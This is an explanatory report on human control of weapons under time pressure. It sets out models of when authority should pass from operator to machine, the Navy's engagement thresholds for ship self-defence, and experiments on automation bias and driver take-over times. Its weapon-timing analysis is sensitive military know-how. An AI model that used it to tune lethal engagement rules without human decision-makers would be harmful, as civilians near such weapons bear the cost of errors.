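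Because the rate is constant, the expected wait after 30 seconds of silence is still 10 seconds, so if waiting was right at the start, it is still right. Scerri and colleagues state the general result that a person who has been given the decision should keep it indefinitely if the chance of a response stays constant and the harm from delay doesn't accelerate.

Weapons rarely meet those conditions, most obviously because their use involves deadlines. With a 14-second window, this operator fails to answer in time in 25% of cases (e^−1.4), even though the average answer takes 10 seconds. With the ship's 41 seconds, the operator fails in under 2% of cases. If the opportunity disappears at the deadline, the best policy in the model for the 80% machine is to wait until just before the deadline and then act.

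Silence can also be a sign that the link has failed, and the longer it lasts, the likelier that becomes. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that enemy jamming has cut the link and no answer will ever come. After about 15 seconds of silence, the chance that the link still works has fallen to two-thirds, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. The machine should then act, whereas it should wait indefinitely if the link were certain to work. A designer who assumes a constant response rate to simplify the mathematics would miss this.

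### Who should have authority when seconds are left

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, asked who should have the final say when time is short. A principle in aviation is that the human must always have the final say. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) used a probability model to argue that following this principle in every situation is unwise.

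His best-known case, described in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should brake and stay on the runway if the plane is below a speed called V1, but take off and make an emergency landing if it is above that speed. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start braking. Inagaki's model accounts for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for the consequences of wrong and late decisions.

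In the model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Authority therefore moves to the computer as the time left to decide runs out, even though neither the pilot nor the computer has become better or worse at judging engines.

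Inagaki also found that the display has to change if pilots are to keep authority throughout. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if the aircraft has not reached V1 and continue if it has, so the pilot has to interpret the message with little time to spare. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. The munition's operator could similarly be shown a recommendation to abort instead of a list of sensor readings. The operator would need less time to decide, but would not see the readings needed to disagree with the recommendation.

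A later model of driving, in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), compares a car that warns its driver with one that brakes by itself. Both have to recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't reacting. The warning also has to make the driver brake, so its chance of success is multiplied by one more probability. If the car recognises 95% of dangers, notices 99% of inactive drivers and gets 70% of them to brake (again, invented figures), warnings prevent 66% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. False alarms are equally common in both cars, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning mostly annoys the driver.

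Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a machine can reduce false alarms by collecting information for longer, but this leaves the person less time to respond to a warning. The same trade-off applies on the ship. If its machine asked after 10 seconds with a rough identification, the operator facing the slow missile would have 46 seconds instead of 41, but would have to decide from less accurate information. The best time to ask depends on whether another second would help the machine or the operator more.

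Automatic braking usually makes driving safer, and its closest equivalent in a munition is an automatic abort. The driving model is therefore much stronger support for giving a machine authority to call off an attack than for giving it authority to attack. The take-off model is closer to the situation of a ship under fire, where both acting and not acting can kill people.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, say it is "not obvious" whether people will accept such a machine. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a car that stopped them from changing lanes. Operators might likewise resent a munition that refused an attack they had ordered, even if it was usually right.

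The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter already waits for the pilot until almost the last moment before acting. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, it does so only after the point at which a pilot would have pulled up, and it has saved 13 pilots. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This works well partly because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so a pilot who does nothing has probably passed out or lost track of where the ground is. Inaction is harder to interpret in a weapon operator, who may be thinking hard about a vehicle on the screen.

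### Who sets the costs

In the worked case, the machine that is right 80% of the time should wait if the penalty for each second of delay is 0.01, and act if it is 0.02. This penalty cannot be derived mathematically, so whoever chooses it largely decides whether a person will have any input in the decision.

The percentages also treat all errors as equally bad, which is itself a choice. For the machine that is right 90% of the time, suppose that half of its errors and half of the operator's are mistaken engagements, and the rest are missed targets. If a mistaken engagement counts as ten times worse than a missed target, waiting gains 0.0275 per second instead of 0.005. The machine should now wait instead of acting at once, only because civilians have been given more weight, with everyone's accuracy and speed unchanged.

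The US Navy has made such choices openly for ship defence, at least within the Navy. Prengaman and colleagues list how often the Ship Self-Defense System is allowed to make each kind of error. It may give operators a false initial alert once in 24 hours and wrongly recommend an engagement once in *x* hours. It may automatically fire its gun at a false target once in 10*x* hours, and automatically launch missiles at a false target once in 100*x* hours. The value of *x* is classified.

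The system needs much stronger evidence to launch a missile by itself than to ask a person about launching one. Collecting that evidence takes more radar detections and therefore more time. The ship's officers choose among thresholds that the Navy has approved in advance. In a dangerous situation they can select "Sensitive" instead of "Normal", which makes the system fire sooner but raises the risk of a false target. Officers who do this decide how much extra risk of error is acceptable to save time, and their decision affects everyone near the ship, including people on any airliner overhead.

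A legal duty, such as the one in Article 57 to call off an unlawful attack, fits badly into this scheme because a duty is supposed to rule out weighing a breach against other harms. If a designer gives a breach a penalty of, say, 50, the software will continue an unlawful attack whenever it calculates that the penalty for calling it off is more than 50.

Scerri and colleagues offer a better tool, although they built it for office use. Users could forbid the software from taking certain actions or require it to take them, whatever its calculation favoured. Some, for example, forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime. The software then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. If every action in some situation was forbidden, it also had to avoid any step that could lead there. By the same logic, a munition that may attack only while its operator can call it off must not enter an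 area where jamming would cut the link, so the rule about the last seconds also restricts the route.

But not all of Article 57 can become a fixed limit. It requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the treaty doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. A limit of "never hit a civilian object" wouldn't work either, because no sensor can guarantee that, so the weapon could never launch. A workable limit must refer to something the machine can detect, such as an operator's abort command or a vehicle with a red cross on it.

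*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) would make the human decision itself one of the fixed limits. Machines would do most of the work around a decision, but a person would still make it. Handing the decision to a machine would save time but sacrifice accountability for the use of force, which the paper calls "an unacceptable exchange". The paper is about contests over what populations think and believe, where a few seconds seldom matter. Applied to a ship with a decision window of minus 6 seconds, its rule would forbid the ship to defend itself unless a decision made beforehand counts as the human decision.

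### What silence should mean

If the operator hasn't responded by the deadline, the machine holds fire if it needs the operator's approval, and attacks if the operator only has a veto. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, treats approval and veto as separate levels of human control, even though the screen and the operator may be the same in both.

When an attack needs the operator's approval, the final A in H(5)A stands for "hold fire" instead of "do what the machine thinks best". In the earlier calculation, a machine that is right 90% of the time should attack without waiting. Now it has no authority to attack, so its accuracy no longer affects who decides. Accuracy still affects the operator's workload, because a less accurate machine will ask about more tractors.

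The rule for unanswered questions matters most when the decision window is short, because operators then run out of time more often. Suppose 70% of the vehicles that a munition matches are lawful targets and 30% are not, and the operator from the worked case has the 14-second window, so that a quarter of the questions go unanswered. If silence means attack, about 7 in every 100 matches end in a mistaken engagement because the answer came too late. If silence means hold fire, no matches end this way, but about 17 lawful targets escape in every 100 matches. With 41 seconds to decide, fewer than 1 match in 100 leads to such a mistake under the first rule, and about 1 lawful target in 100 escapes under the second.

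This calculation probably makes the rule of attacking when the operator doesn't answer look better than it is. It assumes that people are equally slow with all targets, but a tractor that looks like a tank takes longer to recognise than an obvious tank. Tractors are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the questions still unanswered at the deadline.

Silence also has too many possible causes for a machine to treat it as consent. The operator may agree, still be looking, be busy with another munition or be dead, or the enemy may be jamming the link. If silence means hold fire, a cheap jammer can protect a whole column from munitions that need approval. This is a serious military objection and explains some of the interest in weapons that need no link, but it does not make silence better evidence of what is on the road.

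The case for letting a weapon fire when the operator doesn't respond is much stronger on a ship, but even there navies are cautious. Inagaki describes one mode of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system in which the operator has to press the fire button and everything else is automatic, and another in which the ship defends itself without anyone pressing the button. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) reports that the Navy deliberately puts a human decision before the engagement. Besides the software settings, a physical switch with a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can disable the missile launchers. When it is set to do so, no missile launches if the operator does nothing.

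Montgomery, a US Navy commander who wrote the paper at the Naval War College, thinks this default is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer configured to wait for permission has less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit it. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment have made outdated assumptions about how much time people will have to decide. The arithmetic supports this for fast missiles, but it doesn't justify giving up approval for slow ones, because the operator in the invented example had 41 seconds against them.

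The Ship Self-Defense System already allows different rules for different threats. Officers assign rules to sectors around the ship, with conditions such as a minimum speed. In a sample rule from Prengaman and colleagues, missiles and the gun fire automatically at unidentified radar tracks faster than 500 knots, while decoys need an operator. But 500 knots is only about 257 m/s, so this rule would take the decision away from the operator even for the slow missile in the example. If the system were to fire without an operator's response only when there was too little time for a 12-second decision, the threshold for that ship would be about twice as high, roughly 1,035 knots.

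## Experiments on deciding under time pressure and with machine advice

People tend to be less accurate when they answer sooner, because they have usually seen less. The worked case left out this link by treating the operator's accuracy (95%) and average decision time (10 seconds) as independent. Psychologists have measured the link in many simple tasks, mostly with students. Far fewer experiments have tested police officers, cadets or naval crews, or given people advice from a machine.

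### Trading accuracy for speed

A common model treats a decision as a running count of evidence. An operator watching a blurred vehicle picks up small clues for "tank" and for "tractor", and answers once the balance reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives quick answers and many errors. In the simplest version of the model, where clues arrive at a steady rate, the average time a person needs to be right with probability *p* is proportional to

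(2*p* − 1) × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

If the operator takes 10 seconds on average to be right 95% of the time, the same operator could be right 80% of the time in about 3 seconds or 90% in about 7, but would need 17 seconds for 99%. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% takes about 3 more seconds, and cutting it from 5% to 1% takes another 7. This operator therefore cannot reach 99% accuracy in a 14-second window.

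The formula assumes that the operator keeps getting new clues. If the camera shows the same smudge for all 14 seconds, the operator learns little after the first few seconds, and more time would hardly help.

An answer after the deadline is worthless, so it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. Frazier and Yu showed mathematically in 2008 that this is the best strategy, and that people who are unsure when the deadline will come should start doing so earlier. People seem to do this only a little. In 2014, Karşılar and colleagues gave participants 0.8 or 1 second to say which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Answers close to the deadline were slightly less accurate, but the drop was much smaller than the best strategy would produce. The participants may have kept one standard of evidence for the whole trial because a second is too short to adjust it. An operator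 with 14 seconds might adjust more, but the experiment did not test deadlines that long.

How far the standard should fall depends on whether the attack needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. If it goes ahead by default, an operator who is only 60% sure at second 13 that the vehicle is a tank should normally veto it, because the attack has a 40% chance of hitting a tractor.

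### Under threat and without sleep

Shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments give people even less time. In 2002, Correll and colleagues published experiments with a video game in which American students had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones, some of them Black and some white. With 850 milliseconds to respond, the students made few errors, but they were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. With 630 milliseconds, they made more errors, and they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. An operator who expects every vehicle on the road to be a tank could make the same kind of error.

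Fear has a similar effect. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had 36 police officers respond to suspects on a screen who either drew a gun or surrendered. In half of the exercise, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. With the cannon on, the officers shot more of the suspects who surrendered, and their aim was worse. They looked at the same parts of the scene whether or not the cannon was on, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see. Plastic bullets sting, but they are a much milder threat than a missile. The result fits a ship's crew under attack better than the operator of a loitering munition, who may be many kilometres from the target and in no immediate danger.

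Larsen (2001) tested 44 Norwegian military cadets who had barely slept for days. They were ordered to fire at a shooting range where they expected dummies but found people instead. Larsen had disabled their rifles beforehand, and 59% of the cadets pulled the trigger. Obedience may explain this as much as fatigue does, but either should worry a commander who relies on tired operators to call off a planned attack.

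These tasks involve one person and a trigger, whereas a ship's operations room has a team that may have several minutes to decide. The US Navy studied such teams in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, begun after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers put naval officers through simulated air-defence scenarios with ambiguous aircraft, heavy workloads and little time.

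Much of the TADMUS programme concerned training. In experiments that Entin and Serfaty reported in 1999, teams learned to notice signs of stress in each other and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Their leaders also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. These teams did better than untrained ones, including when the workload was high. Other TADMUS researchers built a display that showed the evidence for and against each explanation of what an aircraft was doing. Experienced officers who used it identified dangerous aircraft earlier and spent less time asking each other for basic data. Both results suggest that a navy can shorten the time needed for a decision without asking anyone to think faster. However, the stress in these scenarios came from time pressure and ambiguity, and the participants did not fear for their lives.

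### Experts who consider one option

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. At roughly four out of five of the 156 decision points studied, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in and knew at once what to do. Most of these decisions took less than a minute. The commanders rarely took the time to list their options, compare them and choose the best, as recommended in classical decision theory.

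Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognizes the situation as a familiar type, which suggests a typical action, what to expect and a few cues to watch. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. If there are any, the expert changes the plan or considers the next idea, without comparing options side by side. If events don't match the expectations, the expert reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

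Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) found much the same among officers who ran air defence on Aegis warships. Their main difficulty was working out what was happening, and once they knew, the action was usually obvious. In almost nine out of ten cases, they identified the situation by matching its features to a known pattern. In most of the rest, they built a story that explained odd facts. They compared several courses of action in only about one decision in twenty. If this is right, a display that offers such an officer five options to compare helps with choosing an action, when the officer mainly needs help understanding the situation.

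These interviews were about past incidents, however, and people may remember a decision as smoother than it was. The interviews also can't show that recognition led to better decisions than another method would have. Chess allows a stricter test, since a stronger player can grade every move. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that when players had only a few seconds per move, masters' moves got only a little worse, while weaker players' moves got much worse. But Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters make clearly more mistakes in fast games than in slow ones.

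Chess players also learn quickly whether a move was bad. Kahneman and Klein agreed in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where the situation contains reliable cues and people have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. An air-defence officer may spend a whole career without facing a real missile, so most of this feedback comes from simulators, and its quality depends on the scenarios. Perrin and colleagues (2001) gave experienced US Navy officers the same evidence about an unknown aircraft in different orders, and the later items had more influence on their assessment. An officer who hears just before the deadline that the aircraft is descending may therefore give this report too much weight.

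### When the machine's advice is wrong

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

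Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. They also give lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answer almost twice as often after advice from a well-tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing.

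Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' advantage. This is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task to begin with. During practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give. However, the gap in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

The report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials deserves more caution. The figure seems to count everyone who didn't change their answer, including people who were already right. If so, it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

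The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the rounds with less time also hid more of the aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's original survey of 9,000 adults, has the same problem. Its participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

Participants in another study followed a machine far more often. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in sequence for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again,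 then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials. When it did, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% before they heard the robot to 54% after it disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing. This happened even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

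Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust the robot more than they should have. But they never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and those who changed their minds had rated their confidence in their first answer at only about 50 out of 100. Following the robot's answer was reasonable if they had no idea what they had seen and believed the robot was good at the task, but that belief was wrong because it was guessing.

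More worryingly, participants could think for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the machine. Thinking longer couldn't help them recall a symbol they had forgotten. The cadets had only seconds for their first answer, but in the easier rounds they had seen enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that an operator with 10 seconds and something to check the machine against may be better off than one with a minute and only the machine's answer.

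Some people resist advice from a machine more when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, reports that participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. These findings come from participants' written explanations, and people don't always know why they chose as they did. An operator could refuse to let a machine decide whether a strike is worth a civilian life and still accept its assessment that no civilians are present.

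### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias includes following a machine's wrong advice and failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it. The West Point design couldn't test the second form. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in a simulated cockpit with student participants. When the automated aid failed to report an event, participants with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time, although instruments with correct readings were in view.

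Participants in these experiments have something to respond to every few minutes, whereas a weapon crew may wait for hours or weeks. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. But even his participants knew that jumps would come. A laboratory cannot easily reproduce the situation of an operator whose munitions have selected only real tanks for six months and then select a tractor.

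Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to weapons in a 2004 paper. She argued that people tend to ignore or not look for information that contradicts a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation for tasks such as military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable.

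A machine can also help without recommending anything. In a simulated targeting task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared aids that recommended which friendly unit should attack with one that only organised the relevant information. Reliable aids of either kind sped up decisions. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the aid gave recommendations. This counts against the display discussed earlier that replaces sensor readings with "Go" or "Abort".

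Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that recommendations made people both faster and more accurate at managing simulated uninhabited vehicles. Extra information about the machine's reasoning improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. So the sensible design is probably to show the recommendation next to the evidence for it, if the operator has time to look at both.

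### Approval and veto in the laboratory

Engineers often call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control in a simulated search for targets. Twelve participants each controlled one, two or four drones, with an aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. Performance was clearly better with approval than with veto or manual control. In a later simulation by Cummings and Mitchell (2007), one person controlled several drones that attacked targets. Operators whose automation acted unless they stopped it showed signs of automation bias.

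This favours approval, but twelve people are a small sample, and approval also fails when people are in a hurry. Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 airline pilots fly simulated descents in which the autopilot sometimes proposed something that conflicted with their instructions or goals. The autopilot could not act without the pilots' consent. They often missed the conflict and consented, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the autopilot was going to do more than they expected.

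In these cases the pilots lacked cognitive alignment, since they believed they were approving one action when the machine was about to take another. The same could happen to an operator who thinks "yes" approves an attack on one vehicle when the munition is set to attack the whole column.

### How much the person adds

If people often follow a machine, it would be useful to measure how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to do it:

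human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X stands for the person's decisions and Y for the machine's classifications. H(X) is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the decisions are, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classifications are known. The human share is 0% if the operator always agrees with the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the decisions are unrelated to the machine's output.

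If the machine labels half of all vehicles as targets and the operator agrees with either label 95% of the time, the operator's decisions have 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the machine's label reduces this to 0.29 bits, so the human share is 29%. At 80% agreement, it would be 72%.

To test the measure, Douer and Meyer had 60 engineering and other students inspect simulated factory products. Each product appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer. A classification system also classified each product with a red or green light. They made the task easy or hard by changing how much the lengths of good and defective products overlapped, and every student worked with both a good and a poor system. The table compares the students' actual share with the share a perfectly rational person would have had.

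| Student's task | System | Best human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the good system contributed 46% when they should have contributed 12%. The good system alone was right 87% of the time, but the students who used it performed about as well as a system that is right 84% of the time, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. They trusted their own judgment too much, even though they had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

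This looks like the opposite of what Holbrook and colleagues found, where people gave up good judgements to follow a useless robot, but in both experiments people misjudged how good the machine was compared with themselves. Training operators only to be sceptical would help with the robot but make matters worse with the light.

A large human share is therefore not good in itself. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%, while an expert who examined every image and independently agreed with an excellent machine would score close to zero. The measure can show that a person in the loop has almost no influence on the result, but not whether any influence they do have improves it.

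Douer and Meyer also calculated how much a user should contribute when their priorities differ from those of the machine's designers. In their hypothetical example, the system catches almost every defect but also flags about two-thirds of the good products. A student with the hard task should then contribute 73% instead of 12%, even though the system distinguishes good products from defective ones just as well. For weapons, this means that the person's contribution should be largest when the machine is tuned to avoid missing tanks but the person cares more about not attacking tractors. If the 14-second window leaves no time for an independent judgement, the person cannot make that contribution.

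### Whether more time helps

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether automation bias comes only from haste, in which case a longer decision window would eliminate it. They recruited 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown.

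The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 7% of cases, it led a pathologist to change a correct judgement about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test to a wrong one. This rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 cases each. Time pressure increased the average size of these errors from 19 to 28 percentage points and led the pathologists to give the AI's number slightly more weight.

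Nineteen cases are too few to detect a modest difference, and some people would probably have changed their answer after two weeks without any AI. To the extent that the result holds, more time made bad decisions less severe but no less frequent. That would be an improvement when the answer is a number on a scale, but it doesn't help the driver of a tractor, because a munition either hits or misses.

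Other experiments have found that extra time can either reduce or increase people's reliance on a machine's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes two of them. In one, people saw an AI's prediction before they started, and extra time helped them move far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided by themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. One explanation for both results is that moving away from a starting point takes effort, so more time weakens the influence of whichever answer came first, whether the machine's or the person's own.

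*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied both the order and the time pressure. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a wrong or second-best one. A timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer.

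In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's advice before answering followed bad advice more often if they had a timer. Under time pressure, they also followed bad advice more often than people who had to answer before seeing it. An earlier experiment with 159 people found no clear effect of the timer, possibly because everyone worked both with and without it. After working with the timer, participants kept up their faster pace when it was gone. If operators do the same, a crew that trains mainly against fast missiles may rush its decisions about slow ones despite having plenty of time.

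Time pressure can even improve performance if the machine is reliable enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up found this benefit only when the target was hard to spot. Douer and Meyer's students had the same problem of ignoring a reliable aid. A shorter deadline solves it by stopping people from interfering, but that doesn't require keeping a person in the process.

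Machines might also give people more time by doing their own part faster. The US Air Force has tested this in experiments called DASH, in which AI tools help battle managers plan attacks. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (2025) reports that in the second experiment, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the software made plans about 400 times faster than people, but that not all of them would have worked. In the third experiment, the best tool was faster than military professionals and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

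These trials bear mostly on the commander, because planning happens before the munition's last 14 seconds. The software could give a commander more time to think, but only if someone reserves the saved minutes for that purpose. Checking thirty options at a minute each takes half an hour, and a commander with less time has to let the software select which ones to check. People may also use a fast tool more when they are busy. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study of missile strike planning, participants under time pressure used the automation more often, though their overall strategy didn't change significantly.

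More time is therefore most likely to reduce automation bias if the operator can use it to examine something other than the machine's answer, and has formed a view before seeing that answer. Forming a view first takes longer. In the first alien experiment, people under time pressure took 56 seconds per puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 39 seconds when the advice came first. The extra 17 seconds fit easily into the 277 the operator has with the munition that circles until someone approves, but exceed the 14 available with the munition that will strike unless someone stops it.

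## Simulator studies of regaining the picture and supervising several weapons

In most of those experiments, people were already paying attention when the question appeared, but the munition's operator may have been watching an empty road for half an hour. When a vehicle matches the target profile and the 14-second window opens, the operator may have to work out what has been happening before deciding. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from drivers of automated cars.

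### Why watching is worse than doing

People who have been supervising a machine are slower to take over when it fails than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that works from stored rules, gave participants varying amounts of help in choosing a route. When the program failed, participants who had relied on it took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They perceived the facts about as well as people who navigated without help but understood them less well.

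Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. To plot the refugees' likely route, a person has to think about why the next junction matters, but they can watch software plot the same line on the map without thinking about the junction.

A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people had more trouble recovering from an automation failure when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. This is a concern for autonomous weapons, which carry out the attack themselves.

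A second problem is that vigilance declines during long watches. Mackworth's clock watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse. Swapping people every half hour prevented most of the decline. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a munition seldom misidentifies a tractor as a tank, its operator may therefore be more likely to miss the error when it does happen.

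*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) points out that prolonged passive monitoring can cause fatigue without drowsiness. An officer who checks only that the operator is awake could miss this fatigue.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

When an automated car nears the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over. The time between this request and the limit is the "time budget", the driver's equivalent of a decision window.

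*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Take-over time ran from the request to take over, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies provided 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45.

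That standard deviation measures how much the averages differ, and individual drivers can differ much more. In the experiment with the longest average, where the car counted down from 60 seconds, the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds. The averages exclude drivers who never responded.

Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and about one second faster on their second takeover. Holding a phone or other device slowed them by 1.3 seconds. They also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers often don't respond as fast as they can, because they see no need to. The 2.72 seconds are therefore a poor measure of the time drivers need.

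Even so, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, describes this average as generally considered the minimum for regaining control safely. Zhang and colleagues had warned against using their results to set a safe time budget. The 2025 paper's more useful finding comes from tests of two real cars in situations beyond what their automation could handle. The cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The drivers were formally in charge but had almost no chance of responding.

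Drivers also touch the controls well before they understand the road. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, summarise earlier experiments. In one, drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 and checked a mirror after about 3. In another, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. They needed at least 8 seconds to match the hazard detection of people who had been driving all along. Other studies suggest that steering may take up to 40 seconds to settle.

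A fast response can be a bad sign. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter take-over times to harsher braking and swerving and to moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, since drivers respond faster in emergencies, when crashes are also more likely.

### What drivers can reproduce after twenty seconds

Lu and colleagues measured understanding more directly. They showed 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway to 34 young licence holders at an engineering university. The clips showed the view from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane, lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, and came in random order. Each contained four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors, and no car changed lane or speed.

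When the clip ended, participants reproduced its last moment on an overhead plan of the road. They placed the other cars and marked whether each was slower than their own, faster or equally fast, with no time limit. Two groups saw clips with the same endings but different starting points, so the researchers could separate the effect of viewing time from that of the scene's difficulty.

| What participants reproduced | Viewing time after which accuracy stopped clearly improving |
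|---|---|
| Each car's lane | 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Positions of the cars | 12 seconds |
| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

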